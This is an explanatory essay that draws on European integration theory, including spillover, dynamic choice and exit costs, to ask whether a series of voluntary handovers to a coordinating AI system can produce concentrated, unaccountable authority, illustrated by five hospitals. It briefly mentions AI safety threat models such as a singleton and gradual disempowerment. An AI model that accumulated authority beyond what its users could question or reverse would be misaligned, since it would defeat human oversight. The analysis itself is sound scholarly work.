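# Can step-by-step cooperation concentrate power in AI systems? The evidence from European integration

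## What is the claim, and what would count as concentrated authority?

In political science, integration is the process by which separate governments or organisations come to decide matters together or hand the decisions to a common institution, usually one task at a time. Scholars have studied it mostly in Europe, where six states pooled their coal and steel industries in the early 1950s and 27 now share a parliament, a court and, in most cases, a currency. An old worry is that a series of limited handovers, each sensible at the time, can produce a central authority that governs all the participants and that none of them can hold to account. That worry now also arises with AI systems that coordinate the work of many parties.

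Suppose five hospitals in one region share a few surgeons and scanners, and they let one AI system draw up the rota because it does this better than five separate schedulers. Late supplies keep disrupting the rota, so the hospitals let the system place their orders as well, and joint orders earn a discount. The hospitals then quarrel over who gets scarce drugs and who pays for drugs that expire. Because the system already has the records, they agree to accept its rulings. Ten years later, a hospital that left would lose the discount and the shared surgeons, and it no longer employs anyone who can draw up a rota. The hospitals have created something close to a regional health authority, though nobody proposed one, and neither patients nor staff can appeal against it or vote it out.

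For this to be a real danger, and more than a story, five conditions must all hold:

1. **Each step is voluntary.** The participants agree to every handover for reasons of their own.
2. **Each step creates pressure for another.** Sharing the rota makes it awkward not to share the ordering.
3. **Steps are costly to undo.** The exit cost, meaning what a participant loses by leaving compared with staying, is high.
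4. **Authority gathers in one centre.** The tasks end up in the same hands.
5. **Accountability does not keep up.** The power to question, reverse and dismiss the centre grows more slowly than the centre does.

The claim fails if any one of these conditions fails. If a ministry had forced the hospitals to join, the result might be just as bad, but it would be a takeover, which calls for different defences. If shared ordering created no pressure to settle disputes jointly, the process would stop at ordering. If exit were easy, an unhappy hospital could leave. If three unconnected systems handled rotas, orders and disputes, the region would have plenty of coordination but no central authority. And if the people affected could reverse the rulings and replace the system, the region would have acquired a new public authority of a familiar kind.

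Requiring all five conditions is a strict test. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they are probably not independent. A participant that would be too badly harmed by leaving has also lost its best threat, which is to leave, so the difficulty of leaving tends to weaken accountability too.

### Mitrany, Monnet and Haas

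The first well-known advocate of cooperation task by task wanted it as a way to avoid central power. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist, published the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* in London in 1943, at a time when prominent British intellectuals were campaigning for regional or world federation. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, traces Mitrany's alternative partly to the United States of the 1930s and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal agency that managed a single river basin across the borders of several states. Mitrany wanted international agencies on that pattern, each built around a practical need. (Mitrany also thought that business already knew how to cooperate across borders, and in 1943 became an adviser to the multinational company Unilever.)

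This theory is known as functionalism. Functionalists believed that people of every nation could agree on technical needs, and that experts could meet those needs if power politics did not interfere. *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right* (Hooghe and Marks, 2005) points out that Mitrany thought federations too rigid for this purpose. *David Mitrany on the international anarchy* (Ashworth, 2017) describes his scheme as "an order without an orderer". Cooperation in this scheme is voluntary. It spreads and may well become hard to leave, but that does not by itself produce a government. Authority never gathers in one centre, because the agency for railways and the agency for disease control have different members and no common superior.

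Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning after the Second World War, used the same piecemeal method to pursue the goal Mitrany rejected. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to place French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Declaration of 9 may* credits Monnet with inspiring the proposal. In the text reproduced on the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* page, Schuman argued that Europe could not be built all at once, so governments should begin with a limited, concrete change. Coal and steel were the materials of war, and he expected that producing them jointly would make war between the two countries "materially impossible". The pooling would also be "a first step in the federation of Europe".

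Those last words make Europe an awkward example of a centre that nobody meant to create, because the French government announced the goal in the founding document. The document also provided for some accountability. National parliaments would ratify the treaty, the High Authority's decisions could be appealed, and a United Nations representative would report on its work twice a year. Still, the High Authority's decisions were to bind the member states, which made it a supranational body, an institution above the states that can act without getting each state's approval every time. Six countries joined: France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg.

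The American political scientist Ernst Haas turned the method into a theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), using the coal and steel community as a case study. He defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries are "persuaded to shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". The institutions of that centre "possess or demand jurisdiction" over the existing states, and the process ends in a new political community on top of the existing ones.

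Leon Lindberg, who studied the European Economic Community that followed, defined integration differently in 1963. In his definition, nations give up the desire and the ability to make policy independently of each other, and either decide jointly or delegate decisions to new central organs, while political actors shift their expectations and activities to a new centre. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, call this version more cautious because Lindberg named no end point and left out loyalties. Schmitter is not a neutral observer, since he helped revise the theory from the 1960s on. Under Lindberg's definition, states that decide jointly may be deeply integrated while each keeps a say in the decisions. Haas's definition nearly includes the fourth of the five conditions, but with Lindberg's we have to check separately whether authority has gathered in a centre.

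Haas, Lindberg and their followers, who became known as neofunctionalists, kept Mitrany's idea that practical needs drive cooperation and added politics to it. In their account, interest groups, parties and officials have to notice a need, see an advantage in a common solution and press for it. They used "spillover" to mean the pressure that integrating one task creates to integrate another. Unlike functionalists, they also gave the common institutions a role of their own. In Mitrany's scheme an agency's task determines its shape, but neofunctionalists expected its employees to seek more powers, so that institutions could, as Niemann and Schmitter put it, "progressively escape the control of their creators". The hospitals describe their worry in almost the same words, though the early neofunctionalists mostly welcomed the prospect. Hooghe and Marks note that these early writers expected something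 like a federal polity and were optimistic about how Europe would get there.

### Who has the right to decide, and who decides

Authority is the recognised right to make decisions that others follow. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this right formal authority. They distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, whoever holds the right to make them. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, and a president has formal authority over the executive branch but personally makes only a small share of its decisions.

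Their model shows how the right and the control come apart. A principal, who holds the right to decide, hires an agent to look into possible projects. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability $E$ and the agent does so with probability $e$; for both of them, a higher probability costs more effort. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal does better to accept an informed agent's proposal than to choose blindly, since some of the projects are very bad. Her expected payoff is

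$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is her cost of finding out.

The agent has real authority when he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. Suppose the agent is informed 80% of the time ($e = 0.8$). If the principal is informed 90% of the time ($E = 0.9$), the agent in effect decides 8% of cases. If she is informed only 20% of the time ($E = 0.2$), he decides 64%, even though nobody's formal rights have changed.

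In the equation, the principal's gain from a little more checking is $(1-\alpha e)B$, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and as his aims come closer to hers. A careful principal therefore checks a good agent less. Control can pass to the agent even when nobody is lazy or deceived, and it passes fastest to the agents that perform best.

Aghion and Tirole also list circumstances that shift control from superiors to subordinates: a superior has too many activities to follow, decisions are urgent, or several superiors share oversight, especially if they must agree unanimously before they intervene. All of these apply to the five hospitals, even though no hospital has given up its right to decide. The system changes the rota hundreds of times a day, many changes must take effect by morning, and an override needs five signatures.

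The economist Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park gave language models 20 business scenarios with two options each and tested whether a change of context could reverse a model's recommendation. One was a version of Meta's Llama that had gone through alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model toward values such as safety and honesty. It changed its recommendation much less readily than the version before that training, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to change. The vendor had in effect narrowed the advice a customer could get. Park tested only models, not managers, so the experiments don't show how often people follow such advice. But they suggest that when hospitals lose real authority,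 some of it may go to the company that built the system.

A centre can also lose control. The hierarchies Aghion and Tirole had in mind include one in which a supranational authority is the principal and a country is under it. A European body with sweeping treaty powers and few staff may simply approve what better-informed national officials send it. A list of treaty powers is therefore a poor measure of who governs.

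### Wide, concentrated and unaccountable

For the fifth condition, accountability means that those affected can, directly or through courts and parliaments, demand reasons, overturn a decision and replace the decision-maker. This test is stricter than the usual academic one. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) requires that an actor explain and justify its conduct to a forum, that the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and that the actor may face consequences, which can be as mild as bad publicity. That definition is sensible for mapping the many bodies that monitor the EU, but a centre that faces only embarrassment can continue to govern.

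Bovens does distinguish accountability from transparency and consultation. Publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it, and consultation takes place before a decision, with no judgement afterwards. Publishing a complete log of its rulings and surveying every patient would therefore not make the hospitals' system accountable.

People who argue about central power, in Europe or in AI, often run together three outcomes. Authority is *wide* when common institutions decide in many policy areas. It is *concentrated* when one decision-maker has the last word on matters of weight, in law or in practice, and nobody else can block it. It is *unaccountable* when those affected cannot get reasons, a reversal or a replacement. The worry about step-by-step cooperation is about authority that is both concentrated and unaccountable, and width alone does not establish either.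 (AI safety researchers discuss more extreme endings, such as Nick Bostrom's singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small replacements by AI and without any seizure of power.)

The EU has wide authority, but the treaties divide it among several institutions. The European Commission, the main executive body, proposes new laws and checks that member states apply them. National ministers meet in the Council of the European Union to amend and adopt those laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, must also adopt them, and it approves the budget. The Court of Justice reviews whether the institutions' acts are legal and interprets EU law when national courts ask. The European Central Bank is responsible for keeping prices stable in the euro area. An ordinary law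 needs the agreement of at least three of these bodies. The EU's staff is also fairly small. The European Union's *Set-up and location* page puts the total at around 60,000 for 450 million people, compared with some 140,000 in the French finance ministry alone. But an institution can have a small staff and still hold a lot of power, as the central bank does.

A legally independent central bank has narrow but concentrated authority. It works in one field with a few instruments, but its votes on interest rates change what millions of people pay for their homes, and no minister can undo them. It is less clear whether the bank is also unaccountable. Independent central banks usually publish their reasons and send their heads to answer questions in parliament, and governments choose successors when terms expire. People affected by a decision can therefore learn the reasons for it and eventually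 see the bank's head replaced, but they can't get the decision reversed.

A weights-and-measures office is nearly the opposite. Its standards govern every shop scale and petrol pump in the country, a reach few ministries can match, but hardly anyone fears it because it has so little to decide. A trader who doubts an inspector's reading can try another scale, and the legislature can rewrite the rules.

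The hospitals' system could start out close to the weights-and-measures office. If the hospitals had already agreed on the priorities, drawing up a rota would mostly mean applying them, and any hospital could spot a mistake. But deciding who gets the last crate of a scarce drug means choosing between competing claims, and there is no independent standard to check that choice against. Letting the system settle such disputes adds only one shared task, but it changes the kind of authority the system holds.

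## Can steps that are each voluntary add up to an outcome nobody chose?

They can, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose we score each position one of the five hospitals could be in by its yearly benefit compared with never having joined. Never joining scores 0 and sharing the rota scores 3, so the hospital joins.

The five schedules now depend on each other, so one hospital's late delivery disrupts all of them, and the benefit of sharing only the rota drops to 1. Sharing the ordering as well would give the hospital 2, while leaving would give it −1 because it has dismissed its own scheduler. It takes the second step, and then the hospitals start to quarrel over scarce drugs. To make the chain one step longer than before, suppose that the system's rulings on those quarrels conflict with the hospitals' separate budgets, and someone then proposes letting the system set the budgets too.

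| Proposal | Standing still | Taking the step | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share the rota | 0 (never joining) | 3 | – |
| 2. Share the ordering | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3. Accept rulings on disputes | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 4. Let the system set budgets | −3 | −2 | −6 |

The hospital picks the highest number in every row and ends at −2, worse off than if it had never joined. Nobody forced it or lied to it, and it never misread its options. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that such a problem arises when a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems perfectly suited to them.

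The loss builds up between the decisions. Compared with standing still, the four steps gain the hospital 3, 1, 1 and 1, which makes 6. Friction after the first three steps costs it 2, 3 and 3, which makes 8. In general, if $g_k$ is what step $k$ gains over standing still and $f_k$ is the friction that follows it, the hospital's position after $n$ steps is

$$V_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} f_k$$

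The hospital can keep every gain $g$ positive by refusing any step that would make things worse, but it has no such control over the friction $f$ that follows. The numbers are invented. If friction took away only 1 after each step, the same gains would instead leave the hospital at 3. Much ordinary cooperation probably looks more like this milder case.

The bad ending also needs a costly exit. If the hospital could always go back to a position worth 0, it would have no reason to prefer the third step to leaving, and at the fourth it would certainly leave. Exit doesn't even have to be free. At the fourth proposal, any way out worth more than −2 would beat the step on offer. The value of leaving is a floor under the whole process, and the hospital stays at −2 only because its floor has dropped to −6. (How far the floor drops in real arrangements is a matter for measurement, and Britain's departure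 from the EU provides some figures.)

### Why wouldn't the participant see it coming?

A hospital that foresaw the whole chain and expected to follow it to the end would refuse the first step, because staying out is worth 0 and the end of the chain is worth −2. If it could trust itself to stop, and sharing only the rota stayed worth 1, it could instead join, turn down the ordering proposal and keep the 1.

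Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2014), in *Monnet's Error?*, turn this into an objection to Monnet's method of building Europe. If voters already wanted further integration, politicians could simply propose it and would not need a roundabout method. If voters did not want it and could see the chain reaction coming, they would oppose the first step. Guiso and colleagues conclude that the method needs some deception. They quote Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Commission, who foresaw that the euro would require economic policy tools that no one could yet propose: "some day there will be a crisis and new instruments will be created".

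The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. Voters who are cool towards integration today may come to like it after living with some of it, and Guiso and colleagues themselves list this as one of the two ways the method is supposed to work. In that case the early steps persuade people without deceiving them. The planners, like the voters, also sometimes don't know where the steps will lead.

Even a well-informed hospital may reasonably join if it is unsure how the chain will end. Suppose it thinks the chain will run to −2 with probability $p$, and that otherwise the shared rota will keep yielding 3. Joining is then worth $3(1-p) - 2p$, or $3 - 5p$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.6. The hospital can therefore be right to join even if it thinks the bad ending is somewhat more likely than not.

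Taking small steps is a standard way to deal with uncertainty. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) lists it, along with delegating to others, among the strategies that people and institutions adopt because they know they may err. The hospitals are doing both. But a small step protects against error only if it can be reversed, and by the time our hospital has learned how bad the friction is, leaving is worse for it than staying.

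Short terms of office also make foresight less effective, by removing the reason to act on it. If the hospital takes one step a year, its yearly benefits are 3, 2, 0, −2 and then −2 every year after that. The running total falls below zero only in the sixth year. A director who serves for three years leaves with a net gain of 5, so she has no selfish reason to refuse the first step even if she foresees the later losses. Impatience has the same effect on an owner who never leaves. Anyone who values a benefit next year at less than about 79% of the same benefit now comes out ahead by joining.

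Often there is also no single person who could foresee the outcome. The head of surgery agrees to the rota, the purchasing manager to the joint orders, the lawyers to the dispute procedure and the finance director to the budgets. Each of them looks at one row of the table, and nobody has the job of comparing the last row with the first. The director who joined intending to stop at the rota cannot bind a successor, who will look at 1 and 2 and choose 2.

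### The railway to Ithaca

In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named a related problem that individual foresight would not solve. For example, in the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could, and the line did not earn enough to continue. The railway closed it in May 1959, and the people who had stopped using it were dismayed.

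Each traveller had made many small choices about single trips, and the railway decided to close the line based on their sum. In the passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose option $x$. Together their choices produce the market decision $X = 100x$, which the same hundred people might not have voted for if asked. Kahn thought consumers could be victims of "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. A traveller who saw the closure coming would still have had little reason to take the train on a fine day, because one ticket would not have saved the line.

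The closure may not have been a mistake, since people often like a service to exist as long as others pay for it. Kahn's test was to compare how much each traveller would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running with what the traveller actually spent on them. If the pledges come to more, the market has failed. It is a good test, but Kahn's evidence that pledges would have exceeded spending on the Ithaca line was his own introspection.

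The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to public decisions in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland as owners converted hundreds of small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have preferred to keep the marshes, though he cited no survey. In his account, the big decision emerges only afterwards, from many small ones, and no higher authority ever considers it directly. Odum found that higher authorities get bogged down in their own procedures and leave matters to lower levels by default. Politicians also find it easier to rule on one plot of land than on a plan for a whole coast.

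No central authority grew up in Ithaca or on the marshes, but both cases show how an arrangement can become harder to leave without anyone deciding that it should. Every time a manager lets the shared system fill a shift that the hospital's own scheduler could have filled, the case for employing that scheduler gets a little weaker. Eventually the finance office cuts the post, much as the railway cut the line, without anyone having discussed whether the hospital wanted to keep the ability to schedule its own shifts.

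### When the old option has gone

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states can join an arrangement freely and still end up worse off. He had named the mechanism "go-it-alone power" in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999). Some states can cooperate without the others, and once they do, the others no longer have the option of nobody cooperating. Suppose that a state gets 0 if everyone stays apart, −3 if it stays outside a club that its neighbours have formed, and −1 if it joins. It will join, knowing that it will be 1 worse off than if everyone had stayed apart. The loss happens in a single step, so looking further ahead would not have helped.

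Gruber's European case is the European Monetary System, which governments set up in 1979 to limit swings between their currencies. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), he argues that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only because France and Germany could go ahead without them. On his account, the Italian and British governments would have preferred the earlier floating exchange rates, but floating next to a Franco-German system was worse for them than floating when everybody did.

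If Gruber is right, free exit helps less than the table suggests. A country could leave such a system without penalty and still not get back to 0, because its neighbours would continue to cooperate. Similarly, leaving is worth 0 to a hospital only if the surgeons it used to employ are still looking for work, and they may all have joined the shared pool.

Gruber was attacking the assumption that cooperation benefits everyone who signs up, which the two leading schools of international relations tended to make, according to Cafruny's (2001) review of *Ruling the World*. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join, but disagrees with his explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions. The monetary case also depends on what two governments would have preferred in circumstances that never arose. Italian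 ministers, for instance, may have wanted outside discipline on inflation for its own sake. Gruber's logic would still hold if they did, even though his account of the history would be wrong.

Participants fare worse when someone is actively recruiting them. In the model of Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, a single principal offers contracts to several agents, and an agent without a contract does worse the fewer others remain free. The principal first makes good offers to a number of agents at once, then approaches the rest one by one with terms close to the worst that any of them could get without a contract. If the principal can return to the same agent repeatedly, then in some equilibria the agents can hold out for a while but must eventually give in, and they end up with less than if all had stayed free. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, attributes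 the problem, when everyone can observe the contracts, to each contract's effect on what the other agents would get if they refused.

Suppose two hospitals each have a payoff of 0, and a vendor offers the first a deal that would raise its payoff to 1. Once the first hospital signs, the second would fall to −4 on its own, so it accepts a deal that leaves it at −3. Their combined payoff is now −2. The first hospital would sign even if it foresaw this, because if it refused, the vendor would make the good offer to the second hospital and leave the first with the bad one. Both stay at 0 only if both refuse, and each would have to trust the other not to sign.

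### Is consent to each step consent to the sum?

If the hospital in the table complained about its −2, the obvious reply would be that it could have said no four times. It knew the terms of each proposal, had lawyers, and enjoyed the early benefits. EU governments are in a similar position because every member state ratified every treaty, though scholars dispute how far governments controlled what happened between treaties. Earlier choices also always narrow later ones. A woman who trains as a surgeon at 25 has fewer careers open to her at 40, but nobody concludes that she never agreed to be a surgeon. If a change in options cancelled consent, hardly any long commitments would be binding.

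But agreeing to something means accepting it over the alternatives, and when the hospital agreed to −2 at the fourth proposal, its alternatives were −3 and −6. It never agreed to −2 over 0, because nobody offered it that choice, and by the time anyone could have described the full arrangement, 0 was no longer available. The surgeon, at 25, had a much better idea of what she was agreeing to than the hospital did.

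I think that difference is the one that matters, because agreeing to each step amounts to agreeing to the outcome only to the extent that the participant could foresee that outcome while it was still easy to refuse. A hospital that knew the risk and joined anyway agreed to the gamble, even though it lost. If the people who proposed the shared rota expected the friction and didn't say so, the hospital's consent to the first step is defective, like that of a buyer whose seller hid a fault.

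Gruber's example of Italy is harder to classify. On his account, nobody deceived Italy, and France and Germany had every right to cooperate with each other. Italy's agreement was voluntary enough to satisfy the first of the five conditions, and it is a good reason to hold Italy to the terms, but it is not evidence that Italy gained.

All of this concerns the consent of the people who sign. The hospital's directors, not its patients or nurses, made the four decisions in the table. Some people now subject to the system's rulings arrived after the last step, when it was too late for anyone to refuse the first.

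## How is one step of integration supposed to bring on the next?

In the hospitals' table, friction appeared after each step without explanation, and sharing another task relieved some of it. Neofunctionalists tried to explain where such friction comes from and why people respond to it by integrating more. In 1958 Haas wrote of an "expansive logic of sector integration", and later scholars distinguished three kinds of spillover by the source of the pressure to integrate. Functional spillover comes from links between tasks, political spillover from interest groups and national officials, and cultivated spillover from the people who work for the central institution.

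### Tasks that depend on each other

Functional spillover starts when states integrate one task to reach a goal, then find that the goal also depends on a second task that each state still manages alone. They can accept a worse result or integrate the second task too, and that task may depend on a third.

The standard example is coal and steel. If two countries abolish tariffs on each other's coal but one country's railway charges extra to carry foreign coal, the surcharge has the same effect as the old tariff. A common market in coal therefore needs common rules on freight. Haas at first thought that such links between sectors would advance integration more or less automatically.

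In transport, one step did not bring on the next. The six governments promised a common transport policy in the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, but failed to agree on one for more than 25 years. Kocijan, in *Revisiting the Formative Years of European Transport Policy*, blames vague treaty provisions and the opposing interests of the member states. The Commission blamed the Council for always seeking unanimity when the treaty provided for majority votes. This let a single minister block progress, as the trade magazine Commercial Motor pointed out in *A common policy*. The European Parliament eventually sued the Council. According to *HC Deb 17 June 1985 vol 81 c13W* (1985), in Hansard, the official record of the British parliament, the Court of Justice ruled on 22 May 1985 that the Council had violated the treaty because it had neither secured the freedom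 to provide international transport services nor settled when foreign carriers could work inside another member state. Clear signs of a single policy appeared only from the early 1990s, as Brömmelstroet and Nowak note in *How a court, a commissioner and a lobby group* (2008).

Open borders led to further integration much faster. The plan for a single market included free movement of people, which meant ending passport checks between member states. Without those checks, anyone admitted to one state can travel on to the others, so each state gains an interest in its neighbours' visa rules and external borders. Similar reasoning applies to asylum. One state's strict policy achieves little if a neighbour is lenient, and governments feared that people refused asylum in one country would apply in the next.

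Niemann and Schmitter consider this a strong case of functional pressure, but they add that Europe's borders had always been permeable, so ending the checks may have mattered less than people thought. The Commission and the governments accepted the link anyway and repeated it until hardly anyone questioned it. A link between two tasks therefore has an effect only once decision-makers believe in it, and they may believe in one that is weaker than it looks.

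The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of shared tasks. Among $n$ tasks there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four tasks have 6 possible links and eight have 28. The political scientist Paul Pierson used these figures to argue that pressure for integration should grow as integration proceeds. But the formula gives only the maximum number of links, since many pairs of tasks have little to do with each other.

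### People who organise around the centre

Political spillover comes from pressure by interest groups, and can happen without a technical fault. Once a central body makes rules that affect an industry, firms and unions start lobbying it as well as their national governments. If they like the results, they press those governments for more integration. In the 1980s the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies, campaigned for the single market. A firm that sold in twelve countries had to satisfy up to twelve sets of regulations, and could estimate how much a single set would save.

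Such groups are most likely to seek a common solution when the gains are large and easy to see, and when they have had time to learn how the central institutions work. In 1996 and 1997, when governments discussed whether the Community should negotiate trade in services for all of them, organised business showed little interest. The world trade rules were so complicated that firms struggled to see what they would gain, and they didn't think much was at stake. Groups can also oppose integration, though early neofunctionalists had expected organised interests to move fairly uniformly towards it. When the EU prepared to admit countries from central and eastern Europe, associations in some uncompetitive industries opposed the enlargement.

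National officials may change too. Lindberg noticed that European committees brought thousands of them into regular contact, and he expected them to get used to looking for joint solutions. Later studies found that officials on these committees develop a sense of shared responsibility and are often willing to revise their positions, though their home ministries often influence them more than the committees do. The effect takes time and weakens when an issue becomes politically controversial.

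Cultivated spillover depends on the central institution's staff. Governments that bargain alone tend to settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept. Haas thought that a central mediator could do better by "upgrading common interests", which means combining several issues so that each government gives something up and gets something it wants more. *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (Moravcsik, 2005) reports that France had sought subsidised markets for its surplus farm produce since 1950, while Germany wanted freer trade in industrial goods, which France was less keen on. Talks on industrial tariffs alone would end close to the little that France would tolerate. A package that included farm subsidies could give both countries more of what they wanted and leave them with two common policies instead of one. Scholars dispute how often governments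 needed the Commission to find such deals.

The Commission has also helped to organise the groups that then lobby for its proposals. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet report in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance* that in the 1980s it brought together leading information technology companies, which helped design European research programmes and then lobbied for them. Commission officials were also behind the creation of the European Venture Capital Association, which two decades later helped bring about new stock exchanges for small companies. Demand for more integration is therefore not always independent of the institution that stands to gain from it. It is as if the vendor of the hospitals' system had set up a users' association that then asked the hospitals to share more tasks.

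### Trade, disputes and rulings

Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, two American political scientists, combine these forces in a loop:

1. People who trade, travel or invest across borders run into differences between national rules.
2. They lobby for common rules, or go to court to get rid of the national ones.
3. Common rules never fit every case, so people quarrel over what they mean.
4. Judges settle the quarrels, and in doing so they extend the rules or make them more precise.
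5. Clearer rules encourage more exchange, and the extra exchange runs into the next obstacle.

Two cases about alcohol show how this works. Belgium prosecuted a trader named Dassonville for importing Scotch whisky from France without a British certificate of origin. In 1974 the Court of Justice held that any trading rule that could hinder trade between member states, even indirectly, was equivalent to a quota, which the treaty prohibited. A German importer later challenged a law that kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, because it contained too little alcohol. The Court decided in 1979 that traders could in principle sell in every member state what they could lawfully sell in one, unless the importing state had a good reason to object, such as public health. This principle, known as mutual recognition, became the basis for later legislation.

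Haas had stressed links between policy areas. In this newer version, removing one obstacle to trade reveals the next. Tariffs and quotas had hidden the effect of differing product standards. Once the tariffs and quotas were gone, those standards became the main obstacle for exporters.

The loop also makes it harder to tell whether each step is voluntary. Governments agreed to the treaty and to the Court, but they can't stop firms from suing them, and they need unanimity to change the treaty if they dislike how the Court reads it. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet say they often count spillover only when governments have explicitly ratified the new rules. But a government that earlier blocked a rule may ratify it because it expects to lose in court.

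Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell tested the loop in 1998 with data on trade within the Community, legislation and the questions that national courts referred to the Court of Justice. They found that trade and the legal system stimulated each other. Over time, trade had less effect on litigation and the Community's own rules had more. This is what a self-sustaining process would look like, because the rules themselves would start to give rise to disputes. Two economists, Jean-Yves Pitarakis and George Tridimas, confirmed in 2003 that the legal order led to more trade within the Community, but they did not think that this supported neofunctionalism. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet find that conclusion curious. It seems reasonable to me for that one link, because governments that kept full control might also set up a court to increase trade.

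### When the pressure is strong enough

After the 1960s, few neofunctionalists still thought that spillover was automatic. Niemann and Schmitter give three conditions for functional spillover: the original goal must matter to the participants, it must be strongly linked to another task, and decision-makers must find the pressure compelling. Open borders met all three conditions.

They add that decision-makers must either fail to foresee the later steps or value the first step enough to accept them. They think politicians usually take the first step because they have short time horizons. But in the talks that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, some governments refused to give the Community more power over trade in services, even though they saw the benefits. They feared that the Commission would use the new power to open up service markets inside the Community and to regulate matters that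 belonged to the states, and the Council's lawyers thought this likely. These governments acted like the hospital that turns down the first proposal because it foresees the later ones.

Kollárik (2026), in *European Financial Governance after the Global Crisis*, proposes a stricter model, in which a functional problem triggers a change only when it causes a severe malfunction that small adjustments cannot fix. If he is right, a moderate inefficiency could last for decades, as one did in transport.

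Arne Niemann's revision of the theory also includes resistance to integration, which he calls countervailing forces. One is sovereignty-consciousness, an unwillingness, often rooted in a country's traditions and identity, to hand national powers to a supranational body. Another is domestic constraint. A government may face a hostile lobby or coalition partner, or its laws and economy may differ so much from its neighbours' that common rules would be expensive to adopt. Countervailing forces can stop or reverse integration, and the outcome depends on how strong they are relative to the pressure for more integration.

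Niemann also widened the range of pressures to include problems within a sector that states have already integrated and pressures from outside the region. For instance, European governments began to cooperate on monetary policy after President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971. Niemann treated learning and habit among officials as a separate force, called social spillover, and counted the Court, the Parliament and the government that chairs the Council among the bodies that can cultivate integration.

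### What participants can do instead

Even strong pressure doesn't determine the response. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, describes integration as a series of decision cycles, each set off by a crisis. His *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) names four sources of trouble that cooperation produces. Participants doubt that they are getting a fair share, shared tasks get entangled with unshared ones, the outside world interferes, and partners who now know more about each other become envious. When the trouble is bad enough, they reconsider how many tasks to share and how much authority to give the centre.

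Suppose that late deliveries keep disrupting the hospitals' shared rota. In Schmitter's terms, the hospitals could respond in six ways:

| Response | What the hospitals do | Shared tasks | Authority of the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Let the system place binding orders for all five | More | More |
| Spill-around | Set up a separate purchasing committee in which each has a veto | More | Same |
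| Build-up | Let the system move surgeons between hospitals without asking | Same | More |
| Muddle-about | Telephone each other whenever a delivery is late | Same | Same |
| Spillback | Take surgery out of the shared rota | Fewer | Less |
| Encapsulation | Keep spare supplies, so that late deliveries no longer affect the rota | Same | Same |

Muddle-about and encapsulation look alike in the last two columns, but muddle-about leaves the problem in place, while encapsulation isolates the arrangement from it. An encapsulated rota could run for decades without anyone proposing to share anything else.

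Spill-around matters most for the worry about central power. The hospitals in that row responded to the pressure by sharing another task, so the second of the five conditions holds. The fourth does not, because the new task went to a separate body that each hospital can block. Schmitter thinks early neofunctionalists were wrong to assume that every new power would go to the Commission. The euro crisis produced both spill-around and spillover. Nicoli (2019), in *Neofunctionalism revisited*, classes the main rescue fund, which member states control by consensus, as spill-around, and the transfer of bank supervision to the European Central Bank as spillover.

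Schmitter thinks that encapsulation is the most probable result of any one cycle, and that hundreds or even thousands of international organisations have ended up that way. But he considers spillover the most likely response once an arrangement has survived its early crises and common rules have begun to change what national groups want. Both can be true if few arrangements get that far. By his count in 2002, European integration had been through as many as five of these later cycles without encapsulating.

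He also makes a less obvious prediction about fairness: only participants who are dissatisfied with their share will push for more integration, because the others have no reason to change anything. The moderately dissatisfied will probably ask for wider cooperation, or for a centre with more resources to redistribute, while the very dissatisfied will probably pull back.

### Does a theory with so many outcomes predict anything?

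Andrew Moravcsik, who explains integration mainly by governments' interests and bargaining, argues that the growing vocabulary of "spills" shows how indeterminate neofunctionalism became once its supporters gave up on automatic progress. He also finds Haas's original tests "loose to the point of tautology". The European Economic Community had less centralised institutions than the coal and steel community before it, which should have counted against a theory that central authority would grow. According to Moravcsik, Haas simply redefined "supranational" so that any further integration would count.

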